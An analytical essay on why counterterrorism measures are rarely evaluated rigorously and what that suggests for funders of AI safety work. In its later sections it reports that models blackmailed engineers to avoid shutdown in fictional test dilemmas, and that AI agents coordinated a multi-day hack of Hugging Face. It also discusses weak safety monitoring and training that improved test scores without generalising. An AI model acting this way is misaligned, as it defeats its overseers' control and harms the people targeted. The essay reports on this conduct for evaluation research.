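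A measure that stops attacks completely is easier to recognise than one that halves them, but a period without attacks is still weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate is λ attacks a year, the chance of no attacks in n years is e^(−λn). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, so after n years without an attack, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n a year. Surgeons use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

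After ten years without an attack, the upper limit on the attack rate is 0.3 a year, or about one attack every three years. That would be a large drop for a country that used to have two attacks a year. But if the country used to have one every five years, the quiet decade is only weak evidence that the measure worked, because there was a 14% chance of it even if the measure did nothing.

### Why deaths are harder to analyse than attacks

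Governments care more about deaths than about the number of attacks, and there are more deaths to count. But measuring deaths instead of attacks makes the statistics less reliable, because a few attacks account for so many of the deaths.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, a power law fits the data well:

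Pr(x) ∝ x^(−2.4)

where x is the number of deaths. The chance that an attack kills at least x people then falls in proportion to x^(−1.4), so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. That is a slow decline. If people's heights followed such a rule, a few people would be as tall as buildings.

A power law with an exponent of 3 or less has infinite variance. In practice, this means the average number of deaths per attack never stabilizes as an ordinary average does, because a huge attack eventually changes it. The September 2001 attack on New York killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event in the data, the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq.

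Imagine that a region has 100 attacks before a measure and 50 afterwards, and that each kills ten people. Deaths fall from 1,000 to 500. If one of the 50 later attacks kills 2,749 people, the number reported for New York, deaths rise to 3,239. Although the measure halved the number of attacks, an evaluator who compared deaths would conclude that it had failed badly.

The power law may not be exactly right, since two other distributions, both with finite variance, fit about equally well. Depending on the model, Clauset and Woodard estimate an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York somewhere in the world during those 40 years. If 13,274 attacks leave that much uncertainty, an evaluator with data on only a few dozen cannot estimate how a measure changed the risk of the deadliest ones.

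Evaluators can get around this by counting attacks that kill at least ten people, so that a catastrophe counts only once. But only about 8% of deadly attacks were that severe in the decade to 2007, so an evaluator would need about 550 deadly attacks to get 46 severe ones.

The number of attacks is some guide to the risk of a catastrophic one. In Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012 to 2021, the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 was 19–46% with 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4–12% with 400. These forecasts assume that the proportion of large attacks stays the same, but a measure that stops only amateurs would reduce the count without doing much to prevent the worst attacks.

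### Where rarity is not the explanation

The rarity of attacks explains well why evidence is lacking on whether barriers work in a peaceful city, or whether Channel prevents attacks. It also fits the fact that researchers have managed to study measures against more frequent attacks. Hijackings were frequent around 1970, and insurgents attack often enough for researchers to compare what happens after successful and failed strikes on their leaders.

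The study of behaviour detection at American checkpoints was weak because of its design. The rarity of terrorism doesn't explain the weakness, because the study counted forged documents, prohibited items and arrests among tens of thousands of passengers.

Bellasio, Hofman and colleagues (2018) ran a broader test in *Counterterrorism evaluation*, a RAND Europe study for the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry. They searched for evaluations published since 2013 in English, Dutch and German, and added 11 older ones that experts recommended. Their inventory contains 48 evaluations of 50 policies and programmes.

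Thirty-five of the 48 set out to assess outcomes or impact. They used these designs:

| Design | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| One measurement, after the measure began | 22 |
| Before-and-after comparison or time series, with no comparison group | 5 |
| Quasi-experiment | 8 |
| Randomised trial | 0 |

Most of these evaluators therefore had neither a baseline measurement nor a comparison group. The frequency of terrorist attacks does not explain this, because a programme that aims to change teenagers' attitudes can give participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days, and also give it to a comparison group of teenagers.

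The inventory isn't a representative sample. Bellasio and colleagues admit that another team might have included different studies, and because they started in 2013, they left out some well-known kinds of evidence, such as most of the work on airport screening. Still, they reached a similar view of the rarity of terrorism. They accept that it makes measurement harder but don't think it fully explains why criminologists have done better.

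### Is this field worse than others?

Glazzard reviewed 25 papers and interviewed 15 experts and evaluators for *Improving the Evaluation of Interventions to Counter and Prevent Terrorism*, a study written for a European Commission support project. He listed 22 obstacles to evaluation, from disputed definitions to danger for researchers. His interviewees disagreed about whether these obstacles make the field unusual. Some thought its evaluations were plainly worse than those of crime reduction. One considered them more rigorous than evaluations of peacebuilding, and another pointed out that people in many fields complain about weak evaluation, since few fields can match medicine.

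The best numbers in this dispute come from a 2017 study by Davies and colleagues, which Glazzard cites. They graded 126 evaluations of programmes against violent extremism and 67 of programmes that help people leave gangs:

| Quality | Violent extremism | Gangs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 64% | 15% |
| Medium | 37% | 55% |
| High | 0% | 30% |

Gang research faces many of the obstacles blamed for the scarcity of rigorous evaluation in counterterrorism. Gang members are secretive and sometimes dangerous, and people disagree about who counts as a member. Evaluators nevertheless produced good studies, so these obstacles can't be decisive on their own. Gang crime is much more common than terrorism, which probably explains part of the difference between the two fields. Several of Glazzard's interviewees also attributed part of it to the immaturity of the extremism field.

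That excuse weakens every year. Britain's Prevent programme began in 2003, and American airports have had metal detectors since 1973.

### Secrecy and access to data

Secrecy could explain which measures researchers study. Only five of the 50 measures in the RAND Europe inventory were aimed purely at stopping terrorist groups rather than preventing extremism, and Bellasio and colleagues suggest that secrecy is one reason. Researchers studying deradicalisation in Dutch prisons complained of limited access. In a British prison programme, evaluators could not talk to the participants because staff worried that contact might disturb their progress.

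But drone strikes don't fit the secrecy theory very well. Few programmes have been more secret, but Rigterink was able to study the strikes from the outside. Three of the five purely counterterrorist measures in the inventory were also military. The town hall meetings and art projects in Maryland were not secret, yet their only eligible evaluation was a single survey.

Secrecy also can't stop a government from evaluating its own work. TSA had all the data on its passengers and still ran a poor study. Some good evaluations may be classified, but the American auditors who examined behaviour detection had access that ordinary researchers lack, and they found no valid evidence for it either.

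Some information should stay secret. An evaluation that reveals which bags a scanner misses would help a bomber, and Gordon Clubb warns in CREST Security Review of the risks of too much transparency in sensitive programmes. However, officials can often publish an evaluation's design and overall result without revealing operational details, and Lum and colleagues judged some of the secrecy around counterterrorism to be unwarranted.

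### Measures that start everywhere at once

If every airport in a country installs metal detectors on the same day, the country has no airports without them for researchers to use as a comparison. This problem arose in January 1973, and flights from other countries offered only a rough comparison.

Many national measures are introduced in stages. TSA took about five years to extend behaviour detection from 42 airports to 176. If it had randomly chosen which airports went first, it could have compared them with the ones still waiting, at little extra cost, since the rollout was gradual anyway.

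The RAND Europe inventory gives this explanation only modest support. Four of its 30 national measures (13%) had a quasi-experimental evaluation, compared with four of the other 20 (20%). With such small numbers, the difference could easily be chance. "National" is also a loose label, since a national programme may not reach every town.

### Objections to withholding a measure

A randomised trial usually withholds the measure from some people. Withholding it from someone the police consider dangerous seems reckless, because doing so could endanger the public as well as that person. This is a serious objection to a trial that would leave some people without any help from Channel.

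Glazzard found experts both for and against trials. Those in favour replied that no programme reaches everybody at risk, so some people already go without. They also thought a single programme was unlikely to determine whether somebody commits an attack, and pointed out that most programmes have never been shown to work. The last point matters most, because withholding a programme is unfair only if it helps.

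One interviewee added that the ethical argument rarely comes up. Funders and programme staff usually don't consider a trial, and when they reject one, the reasons tend to be cost and practicality.

The objection also doesn't apply to most of what researchers could study. A student in the control group of a counter-narrative trial loses nothing important. At the checkpoints, every passenger went through ordinary screening, and the experiment only changed whom officers picked for an extra search. Where ethics rules out an untreated group, as it might for Channel, researchers could still run a trial of extra help.

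### Unclear aims

An evaluator needs to know what a programme is supposed to achieve, but many programmes make this hard to determine. According to Glazzard, their designers promise unrealistic results, bundle several activities together so that nobody can tell which one worked, or hide the link with terrorism because the subject is politically sensitive. A designer might say a youth project promotes "resilience" without explaining what a resilient teenager would do differently.

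The clearest example is the casework programmes, whose staff could not agree whether a client who leaves the group but keeps extremist views is a success. RUSI's *Review of CT and P/CVE Activity Effectiveness*, a set of literature reviews for the Dutch foreign ministry, recommends settling the aim at the start and designing combined programmes so that evaluators can assess each part separately.

But researchers have neglected even measures with clear aims, such as barriers meant to stop lorries from reaching crowds. Evaluators can also choose outcomes themselves. Governments had various reasons for killing the leaders of armed groups, and researchers measured whether the war ended and how many attacks followed.

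Vague aims probably protect a programme from a bad result more than they prevent an evaluation, because staff can always find something that improved if the aim is flexible enough.

### Unpublished evaluations

Some of the missing evaluations may have been done but not published. Four of the people Glazzard interviewed mentioned the lack of public evaluations, and when he asked for examples of good ones, several of those they named were not public. Confidentiality is one reason, and some interviewees suggested another is that funders and the organisations they pay don't want to reveal that a project achieved little.

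Withholding unfavourable evaluations, if common, does more damage than a shortage of evaluations alone. Suppose ten evaluations of a useless programme each have a one in ten chance of finding a benefit by luck. If only the favourable results are published, readers will see, on average, one success and no failures. Better statistics can't fix this, because readers don't know about the other nine evaluations.

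But unpublished work is unlikely to explain most of the gap. According to RAND's *How to evaluate counterterrorism policies and interventions*, a summary of the same project, the inventory includes both published and unpublished evaluations but no randomised trials. And publishing a weak study, such as the one on behaviour detection, lets other people find its faults but doesn't make it more rigorous.

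### What funders ask for

An organisation that runs a youth programme has little reason to pay for a study that might show the programme doesn't work. The funder does have a reason, at least in theory, because it could spend the money on something better. Whether the programme is evaluated well therefore depends a lot on what the funder demands.

In 2006, Lum and colleagues found no sign that the small share of American counterterrorism spending devoted to research was funding programme evaluations. Representative Christopher Shays opened the 2004 congressional hearing on the subject by saying that the plural of "anecdote" is not "data", but the discussion then turned to strategy documents.

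Glazzard's interviewees described funders of later programmes who preferred simple theories and ambitious promises, and who would not pay for rigorous methods. Programmes often brought in evaluators near the end, too late to measure what participants had been like at the start. This may be why so many studies in the RAND Europe inventory have only one measurement. Several evaluators in the inventory also blamed small budgets for small samples.

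Landes estimated the cost of each prevented hijacking in 1978. Forty years later, Bellasio and colleagues found no economic evaluations among the 48 they reviewed, so funders could not use them to judge whether a programme was worth its price.

Independent evaluators conducted 42 of the 48 evaluations. Hiring an independent evaluator evidently isn't enough to ensure rigor if the evaluator starts late and has nothing to compare the results with.

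Politics is one reason funders don't ask for more rigorous evaluation. After an attack, ministers are under pressure to act quickly, and RAND names both the pressure and the speed as causes of the lack of evaluation. An official who delays a popular measure to test it will also get the blame if an attack happens in the meantime. But speed explains the lack of evaluation only in the first few months, and TSA ran behaviour detection for more than a decade.

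### A funder that does ask: the Youth Endowment Fund

In 2019, the British Home Office, which also runs Prevent, gave £200 million to a new charity called the Youth Endowment Fund. The charity has ten years to find out how to keep young people out of violence. It requires an independent evaluation of everything it funds, with the plan published before the study begins and the results published whatever they are.

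By April 2026 the fund had commissioned almost 100 evaluations. Sixty of them measure impact, and most of those are randomised trials, according to *Conducting Evaluations in the Context of Tertiary Prevention of Youth Crime* (Acquah, Kung and Sherlock, 2026). Acquah, Kung and Sherlock work for the fund, so they have an interest in its reputation, but they are frank about what went wrong.

The trials met almost every obstacle that is said to make counterterrorism impossible to evaluate. The most common objection was that the trials were unethical. In one programme, social workers hesitated to refer families who might end up in the control group, but referrals improved after staff visited them and explained the trial in plain language. In a hospital project for young victims of violence, the evaluators hoped to recruit 150 people for a pilot, but only one agreed to take part.

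The fund found ways around some of these problems. For the hospital project, it switched to a retrospective quasi-experiment using existing data. When youth clubs are too small for individual trials, the fund combines many of them in one. A trial of boxing, for example, involves 40 clubs and 3,600 young people. Some evaluators use police records instead of questionnaires, under agreements that keep names, dates of birth and full addresses out of the data. Counterterrorism researchers could use the same method to follow people without learning who they are.

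The largest test of a programme for people already involved in violence is a trial of "focused deterrence", in which police warn people of swift punishment while other services offer help. It has nearly 3,000 participants in five places and should be able to detect a 20% fall in violent offences. The results are due in 2028.

Even well-funded and determined efforts did not always produce useful answers. A London trial of therapy-based support enrolled over 1,600 children, but its main analysis excluded 44% of them because they did not complete the follow-up questions. Fewer than 1% of the children offered the support received the intended 36 sessions. In a mentoring trial, participants had an average of 14 sessions instead of 24. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect on its main outcome, and it is hard to tell whether the approaches were ineffective or the children received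 too little support.

The fund also studies a more common outcome than terrorist attacks, an advantage that more money would not give a counterterrorism agency. If 30% of the young people in a trial would otherwise commit a violent offence, the trial needs about 860 people in each group to detect a reduction of a fifth. If the outcome is a terrorist attack that one person in 1,000 would commit, detecting the same proportional reduction takes about 350,000 people in each group. A counterterrorism version of the fund would therefore have to study more common outcomes, such as whether people reoffend, join a group or accept help.

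Even so, the comparison is strong evidence that such studies are practical. Acquah and colleagues say that large trials in British youth justice were rare, and they still are outside the fund. The change came when one funder made evaluation a condition of its funding. The same government department has spent far longer on Prevent, whose main evaluation apparently has no comparison group.

### Recent cuts in the United States

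The US government, by contrast, has cut some of its funding. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended its support for a University of Maryland project that recorded terrorism and other targeted violence in the United States. Later that year it cancelled grants for local prevention programmes. It is unclear how much of this work has since received funding from other sources.

These cuts will make future evaluations harder, though they can't explain why earlier reviewers found so few rigorous ones. A time series is useful only if someone keeps collecting the data in the same way. Researchers can fill some gaps later from news archives, but small attacks and failed plots are easy to miss.

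## What the record suggests for funding work on AI risk

Some philanthropists and governments pay for work meant to prevent a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, such as an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. This work is even harder to evaluate than counterterrorism. Funders in both fields can't observe the disasters they prevented, but counterterrorism funders know roughly how often terrorists attacked in the past. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that funders of AI risk work fear, so they have no past rate to compare with.

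Waiting doesn't help much either. Suppose a funder believes that the chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is 10%, or 9% if its programme works, and considers it equally likely that the programme works or does nothing. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe:

chance of this if the programme works = 0.91

chance of this if it does nothing = 0.90

updated chance that it works = 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.90) ≈ 50.3%

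After a decade the funder knows almost nothing new about its programme, and there is no second world to add to the sample.

Funding for work on AI risk is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation for the same year, along with an expected $1 billion from Coefficient.

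### How funders judge their grants

At Coefficient Giving, a staff member investigates a proposal and writes up the case for and against it. In 2026 the organisation shortened these investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one other person. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to involve top mathematicians in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because AI might transform the world within a few years. It treats the total amount it grants as a proxy for how many good opportunities it finds, and acknowledges that moving money isn't the goal.

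In global health, the same organisation explicitly estimates the benefits of its grants. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) describes a grant to test a cholesterol drug against tuberculosis. About 6% of treated patients die. Staff guessed that the drug might cut this by a tenth and that the trials had a 40% chance of success. They estimated a return of about 3,000 times the cost, above their minimum of roughly 2,000. A year later, they thought that 30% would have been a better guess for the trials, but that the grant had probably brought the drug forward by three years instead of the one they had assumed.

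Many of these inputs are guesses, as they would be for a grant on AI. But a funder of AI safety has no equivalent to the measured 6% death rate, or to the later trials that can show whether the drug lowers it.

Coefficient has also tried to evaluate its earlier field-building grants. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys in 2020 and 2023 that asked a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed fairly likely to, what had influenced their careers. This is a sensible way to find out which programmes people remember as important. It can't show how many participants a programme put off or failed to influence, because most of those people would not be in the sample.

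The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. The fund relied mainly on part-time managers who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. It is closing in 2026, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says its track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people, which a new team can't inherit.

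The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm called the S-process. Evaluators rank projects, each donor decides which evaluators to follow and in what proportion, and donors who want to support the same project share the cost. Funders have distributed over $100 million this way. The procedure combines judgements neatly, but it doesn't by itself test whether they were right.

Donors can find few outside evaluations of these funds. Giving What We Can, a charity that assesses funds for donors, last evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and planned to do so again (*GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*), but the fund closed first. In 2026 the charity approached eight candidates in catastrophic risk, and only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready to be evaluated (Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*). It plans several more evaluations for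 early 2027, including one of the Long-Term Future Fund's successor.

### Training programmes without a comparison group

Fellowships and courses that prepare people for jobs in AI safety should be among the easiest grants to evaluate. Getting a job is common and visible, and most of the programmes reject far more people than they accept. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined what 17 of them had published:

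| Practice | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Compared participants with rejected applicants or any other group | 0 |
| Chose the outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published the full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

At least $70 million has gone into such programmes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't say what counts as impactful or how many graduates it asked. Its figure is only a little more informative than the Home Office's claim, which nobody could trace to a source, that 90% of people left Channel at lower risk.

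MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, publishes more than most. But only 46% of its alumni answered the survey that Thomas-Walters examined. Suppose 80% of those who answered worked in AI safety. The share among all alumni could then be anywhere from 37% (if none of the others did) to 91% (if all of them did).

Even a complete survey of the alumni would not show what they would have done without the fellowship. Thirty per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might have entered the field on their own. When MATS asked an earlier cohort how they would otherwise have spent the winter, 24% said they would have done alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Respondents could choose several answers, so between 24%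 and 37% expected to do such research anyway. There was a similar problem with the Maryland volunteers, who were probably never likely to become extremists.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into the field sooner, not to find people who would never have joined. That is a reasonable aim, and an evaluator could test whether MATS achieves it by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find a first job. Kidd also reported that Coefficient had investigated MATS in detail several times but had never published the findings. The funder may therefore know more than is public, but nobody else can check its reasoning or learn from it.

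The most informative assessment is of AI Safety Camp, a programme with very little money. The camp commissioned Arb Research, which surveyed and tracked participants and estimated that 5–10% plausibly became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. Arb at least tried to measure the programme's effect, and the result is less flattering than a placement rate. But without a comparison group, the estimate depends on judging what each participant would have done without the camp.

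### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

A year without an AI catastrophe is as ambiguous as a year without a terrorist attack. Safety work may have prevented a catastrophe, or AI systems may not yet have been capable of causing one.

If AI hasn't caused a catastrophe mainly because its capabilities are limited, people who fund alignment training can't count the absence of one as a success. The protection would also be temporary, since models keep improving. Because of that improvement, a run of years without a catastrophe can't be used to calculate a statistical upper limit on its rate, as the calculation assumes the rate is constant.

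Outsiders can at least check a developer's argument that its models are safe. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a research group that tests AI models, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long and also covers chemical and biological weapons and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains.

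METR reviewed one company's argument rather than a grant, so applying its conclusion to funders is an inference. METR assessed the quality of the evidence, as GAO did for behaviour detection, and a poorly supported claim may still be true.

Access mattered in both fields. GAO could examine data that TSA would not have given to an ordinary researcher. METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A funder who can't measure prevented catastrophes can still pay outsiders to examine the argument that a safeguard works, and can insist that they see the material behind it.

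### When better test scores don't mean safer models

Funders can't count catastrophes, so they have to use surrogate outcomes, which are useful only if improving them also improves the outcomes people care about. For technical research, the usual surrogate is how a model behaves in a test.

Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on cases similar to the test dilemmas improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate audits.

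Other training methods generalised better. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

A funder who paid for the direct training and saw only the test scores would have wrongly concluded that the training had made the model safer. This is like judging a school course by its effect on average attitudes when the few dangerous pupils haven't changed.

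But the AI researchers could discover the problem within the same project, by testing the model in situations unlike those in its training. Very few evaluators of extremism programmes have had a comparable test. Funders could make such testing a condition of a grant, and pay someone else to write a test that the grantee doesn't see until the training is finished. This test would still be a surrogate, because a model that behaves well in every audit may not do so when it has real power, and results from an older model may not hold for a much more capable one.

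### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters suggests evaluating fellowships with a regression discontinuity, a quasi-experiment that compares people just above and just below a cutoff. Programmes score their applicants anyway, and someone who misses a place by one point is probably much like someone who gets in by one point. A simple version of the model is

Y = a + b·(score − cutoff) + c·D + error

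where Y is 1 if the person works in AI safety 18 months later and 0 if not, and D is 1 for accepted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The term b allows for stronger applicants doing better anyway, and c is the jump at the cutoff, which estimates the effect of the programme.

In an invented example, 20% of people who scored 60 work in AI safety, compared with 30% of those just below a cutoff of 70 and 45% of those just above it. The estimated effect is the difference at the cutoff, 15 percentage points, but an impact report would probably have said that 45% or more of participants found jobs in AI safety.

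Researchers can usually find out from public sources where past applicants work, so the programme needs no new survey. It does need permission or another legal basis to use their old applications this way. Researchers have used similar designs to study early-career science grants and a start-up accelerator.

The main obstacle is sample size. Even with admission by lottery, a study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%. A regression discontinuity needs more, because it also has to estimate how outcomes vary with applicants' scores. In one round, ARENA, a technical training programme, had about 370 applications for 30 places. If only ten people on each side of the cutoff are close enough to compare in each round, one programme would need at least 16 rounds. Seventeen programmes that pooled their data could have 170 people on each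 side after one round each, but the result would be an average effect across quite different programmes.

The comparison can also exaggerate the benefit. If an accepted applicant takes a job that a rejected one would otherwise have gotten, the study counts one more person employed in the first group and one fewer in the second, but the field gains nobody. A trial of barriers is distorted in the same way if attackers drive from a protected city to an unprotected one. This could matter a lot here. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of experienced managers and mentors. Asking employers whom they would have hired instead would help.

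A discontinuity design also measures the effect only on people near the cutoff. If a fellowship does most of its good by speeding up the work of two or three exceptional people who would have been admitted under almost any rule, the study will miss that benefit.

### Lotteries and staged starts

A lottery among applicants of similar merit would give a cleaner comparison. The programme would accept its clear favourites as usual, reject the clearly unsuitable and draw lots for the remaining places. Kidd objects that every cohort counts because powerful AI may be only a few years away, so choosing even slightly worse fellows could have serious consequences.

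How much a programme loses by selecting applicants by lottery depends on how well selectors can tell them apart. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's comparison of early and later ratings of the promise of 60 junior researchers. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and of the two who did best, one had first seemed somewhat above average and the other below average. This is weak evidence because it is one person's retrospective assessment, but it suggests that a lottery restricted to the middle of the list would lose little. A programme that finds even this too risky can still study its past applicants, which doesn't change who gets in.

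Funders could use the same idea for grants. The Long-Term Future Fund tracked which proposals it had only just accepted or rejected, and published fictionalised examples in *The Grant Decision Boundary*. Someone could still find out what happened to the people who submitted the real proposals. Grants vary more than fellowships do, so the comparison would work best for similar requests, such as six-month stipends for independent research.

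Staged starts suit programmes that expand from place to place. Suppose a funder wants to support courses at forty universities but can hire enough staff for only twenty in the first year. If it draws lots for which twenty start first, it can compare how many students from each group apply for jobs in the field. Drawing lots adds no delay, because twenty universities would have had to wait anyway. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint, so it may often be in this position. TSA could have done the same with behaviour detection but did not.

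### Forecasts recorded in advance

Some grants, such as those for a new institute or a single large research project, have no comparison group. A funder can still write down what it expects before it pays. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff did this. They might, for example, give a 70% chance that a grantee would reach a certain milestone within a year. They could then check how often the things they thought 70% likely had happened. Their record was fairly good overall, although events they had given less than a 10% chance (6% on average) happened 12% of the time.

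The same post acknowledges that Open Philanthropy usually let forecasters judge whether their own forecasts had come true, and that the forecasts it scored were not a random sample. Both weaknesses are easy to fix. A colleague could score a random selection, and staff could also make forecasts about the proposals they reject. If rejected applicants who found other funding reached their milestones about as often as funded ones, the funder would have reason to question how it selects proposals.

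Forecasts make it harder to redefine success afterwards, as the practitioner did by excluding a client who had gone to Syria. But they don't estimate a grant's effect. The grantee might have reached the milestone without the grant, and a funder can predict papers and hiring perfectly even if neither reduces the risk. Predicting the risk itself over decades doesn't solve this. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at old forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because they were often too vague to judge.

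### Where the analogy fails

The evidence about airports and drone strikes shows how officials and researchers came to know so little about measures that cost governments billions. It can't show whether any AI grant works, and counterterrorism differs from AI safety in ways that affect what funders should copy.

AI researchers' biggest advantage over counterterrorism researchers is that they can experiment on the thing they are worried about. They can train two copies of a model differently and give both the same task. Rare behaviour is also less of an obstacle. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs, showing that a new method halves the rate takes about 46 expected cases under the old method, or 46,000 runs for each version. An automated test can do that many runs, whereas a peaceful country would need decades to record 46 attacks. Testing is still difficult for behaviour that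 occurs once in a billion runs, or only in situations nobody has thought to test.

This applies mostly to technical work. A grant for a fellowship or a policy institute acts on people, and its effect on catastrophic risk depends on a long series of steps. The fellow has to join the field, do useful research and persuade a company to use it. A comparison of applicants could test the first step and perhaps part of the second. It can even be unclear whether the final effect is good or bad. Kidd points out that people in AI safety seriously disagree about whether RLHF, a common method of training models on human ratings, has made AI safer or more dangerous.

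The other large difference is that counterterrorism agencies could learn from failure. American airports began to screen all passengers after 124 hijackings in five years, and researchers could then study the fall in hijackings. The worst AI catastrophe might leave nobody to study it. This makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence than a health ministry would accept. Funders also have reason to test precautions early, because they may not get a later chance to find out that one doesn't work.

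Smaller failures do occur, and people can investigate them. Coefficient Giving mentions an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher at one of Coefficient's grantees helped with an independent investigation. Evaluators could count such incidents if they were recorded consistently, but a safeguard that prevents many small incidents might do nothing to prevent the worst ones.

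### Acting without outcome data

The main argument for funding AI safety without outcome data uses expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. If a $10 million grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves an expected 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, at $1,250 each. That would be an excellent use of money, and a funder who waited for proof would never make the grant.

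The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-a-million probability. If the true probability is one in a billion, each life saved costs $1.25 million, and no data on past catastrophes can show which figure is closer. The calculation does show that a funder can justify a grant without being confident it will succeed, but it can't help a funder choose between two grants when both probabilities are guesses.

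A related argument is that a few grants produce most of the benefit. EA Funds expects most of the grants from its new Transformative AI Fund to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. If one grant in a hundred is such a success, a review of fifty has a 61% chance of containing none, in which case a good fund would look useless. Evaluators who compare deaths from terrorism have the same difficulty, because a handful of attacks dominate the total. But a bad fund could make the same argument, because a good fund that hasn't yet had a great success looks the same as one that never will.

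Counterterrorism spending also grew on plausible reasoning. After September 2001 it seemed obvious that governments should do more. Screening passengers for guns and training officers to notice frightened passengers were both plausible ideas with sensible supporters. Hijackings fell after gun screening began, but TSA spent about $1.5 billion on the second idea without ever showing that it worked. An official could not have known from good reasoning alone which idea deserved the money.

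The counterterrorism record is a reason for AI funders not to let a strong argument replace checking what can be checked, such as whether a fellowship changes careers or a training method works outside its own test. It doesn't show that they are wasting their money. Some untested counterterrorism measures probably worked, and many untested grants may have worked too.

Whether a particular evaluation is worth paying for is itself a question of expected value. Roughly,

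value of the evaluation = p · M · g − cost

where p is the chance that the result changes the funder's decision, M is the money still unspent when the result arrives, and g is how much more good each redirected dollar would do, as a fraction of a dollar's worth of the alternative. Suppose an evaluation costs $1 million, p is 0.2 and g is 0.5. With $30 million still to spend, the evaluation is worth $3 million before its cost, so the funder should pay for it. With $5 million left it is worth only half a million, and the funder should not.

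If AI transforms the world within 18 months, a study that checks people's careers after 18 months will come too late to be useful, though a test on a model might take only weeks. If the change takes longer, most of the money is still to come. EA Funds cites an estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early spending going towards making the transition to advanced AI go well.

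Evaluations planned now would then inform decisions about far more money than has been spent so far, but only if someone sets aside funds for them before the programmes begin. The Youth Endowment Fund has set aside money for evaluation since its first year. A funder spending $1 billion a year on AI safety could reserve 1%, or $10 million, for comparison groups, independent tests and reviews like METR's. The 1% is only an illustration, and the right share depends on how many of the funder's decisions the results could still change.
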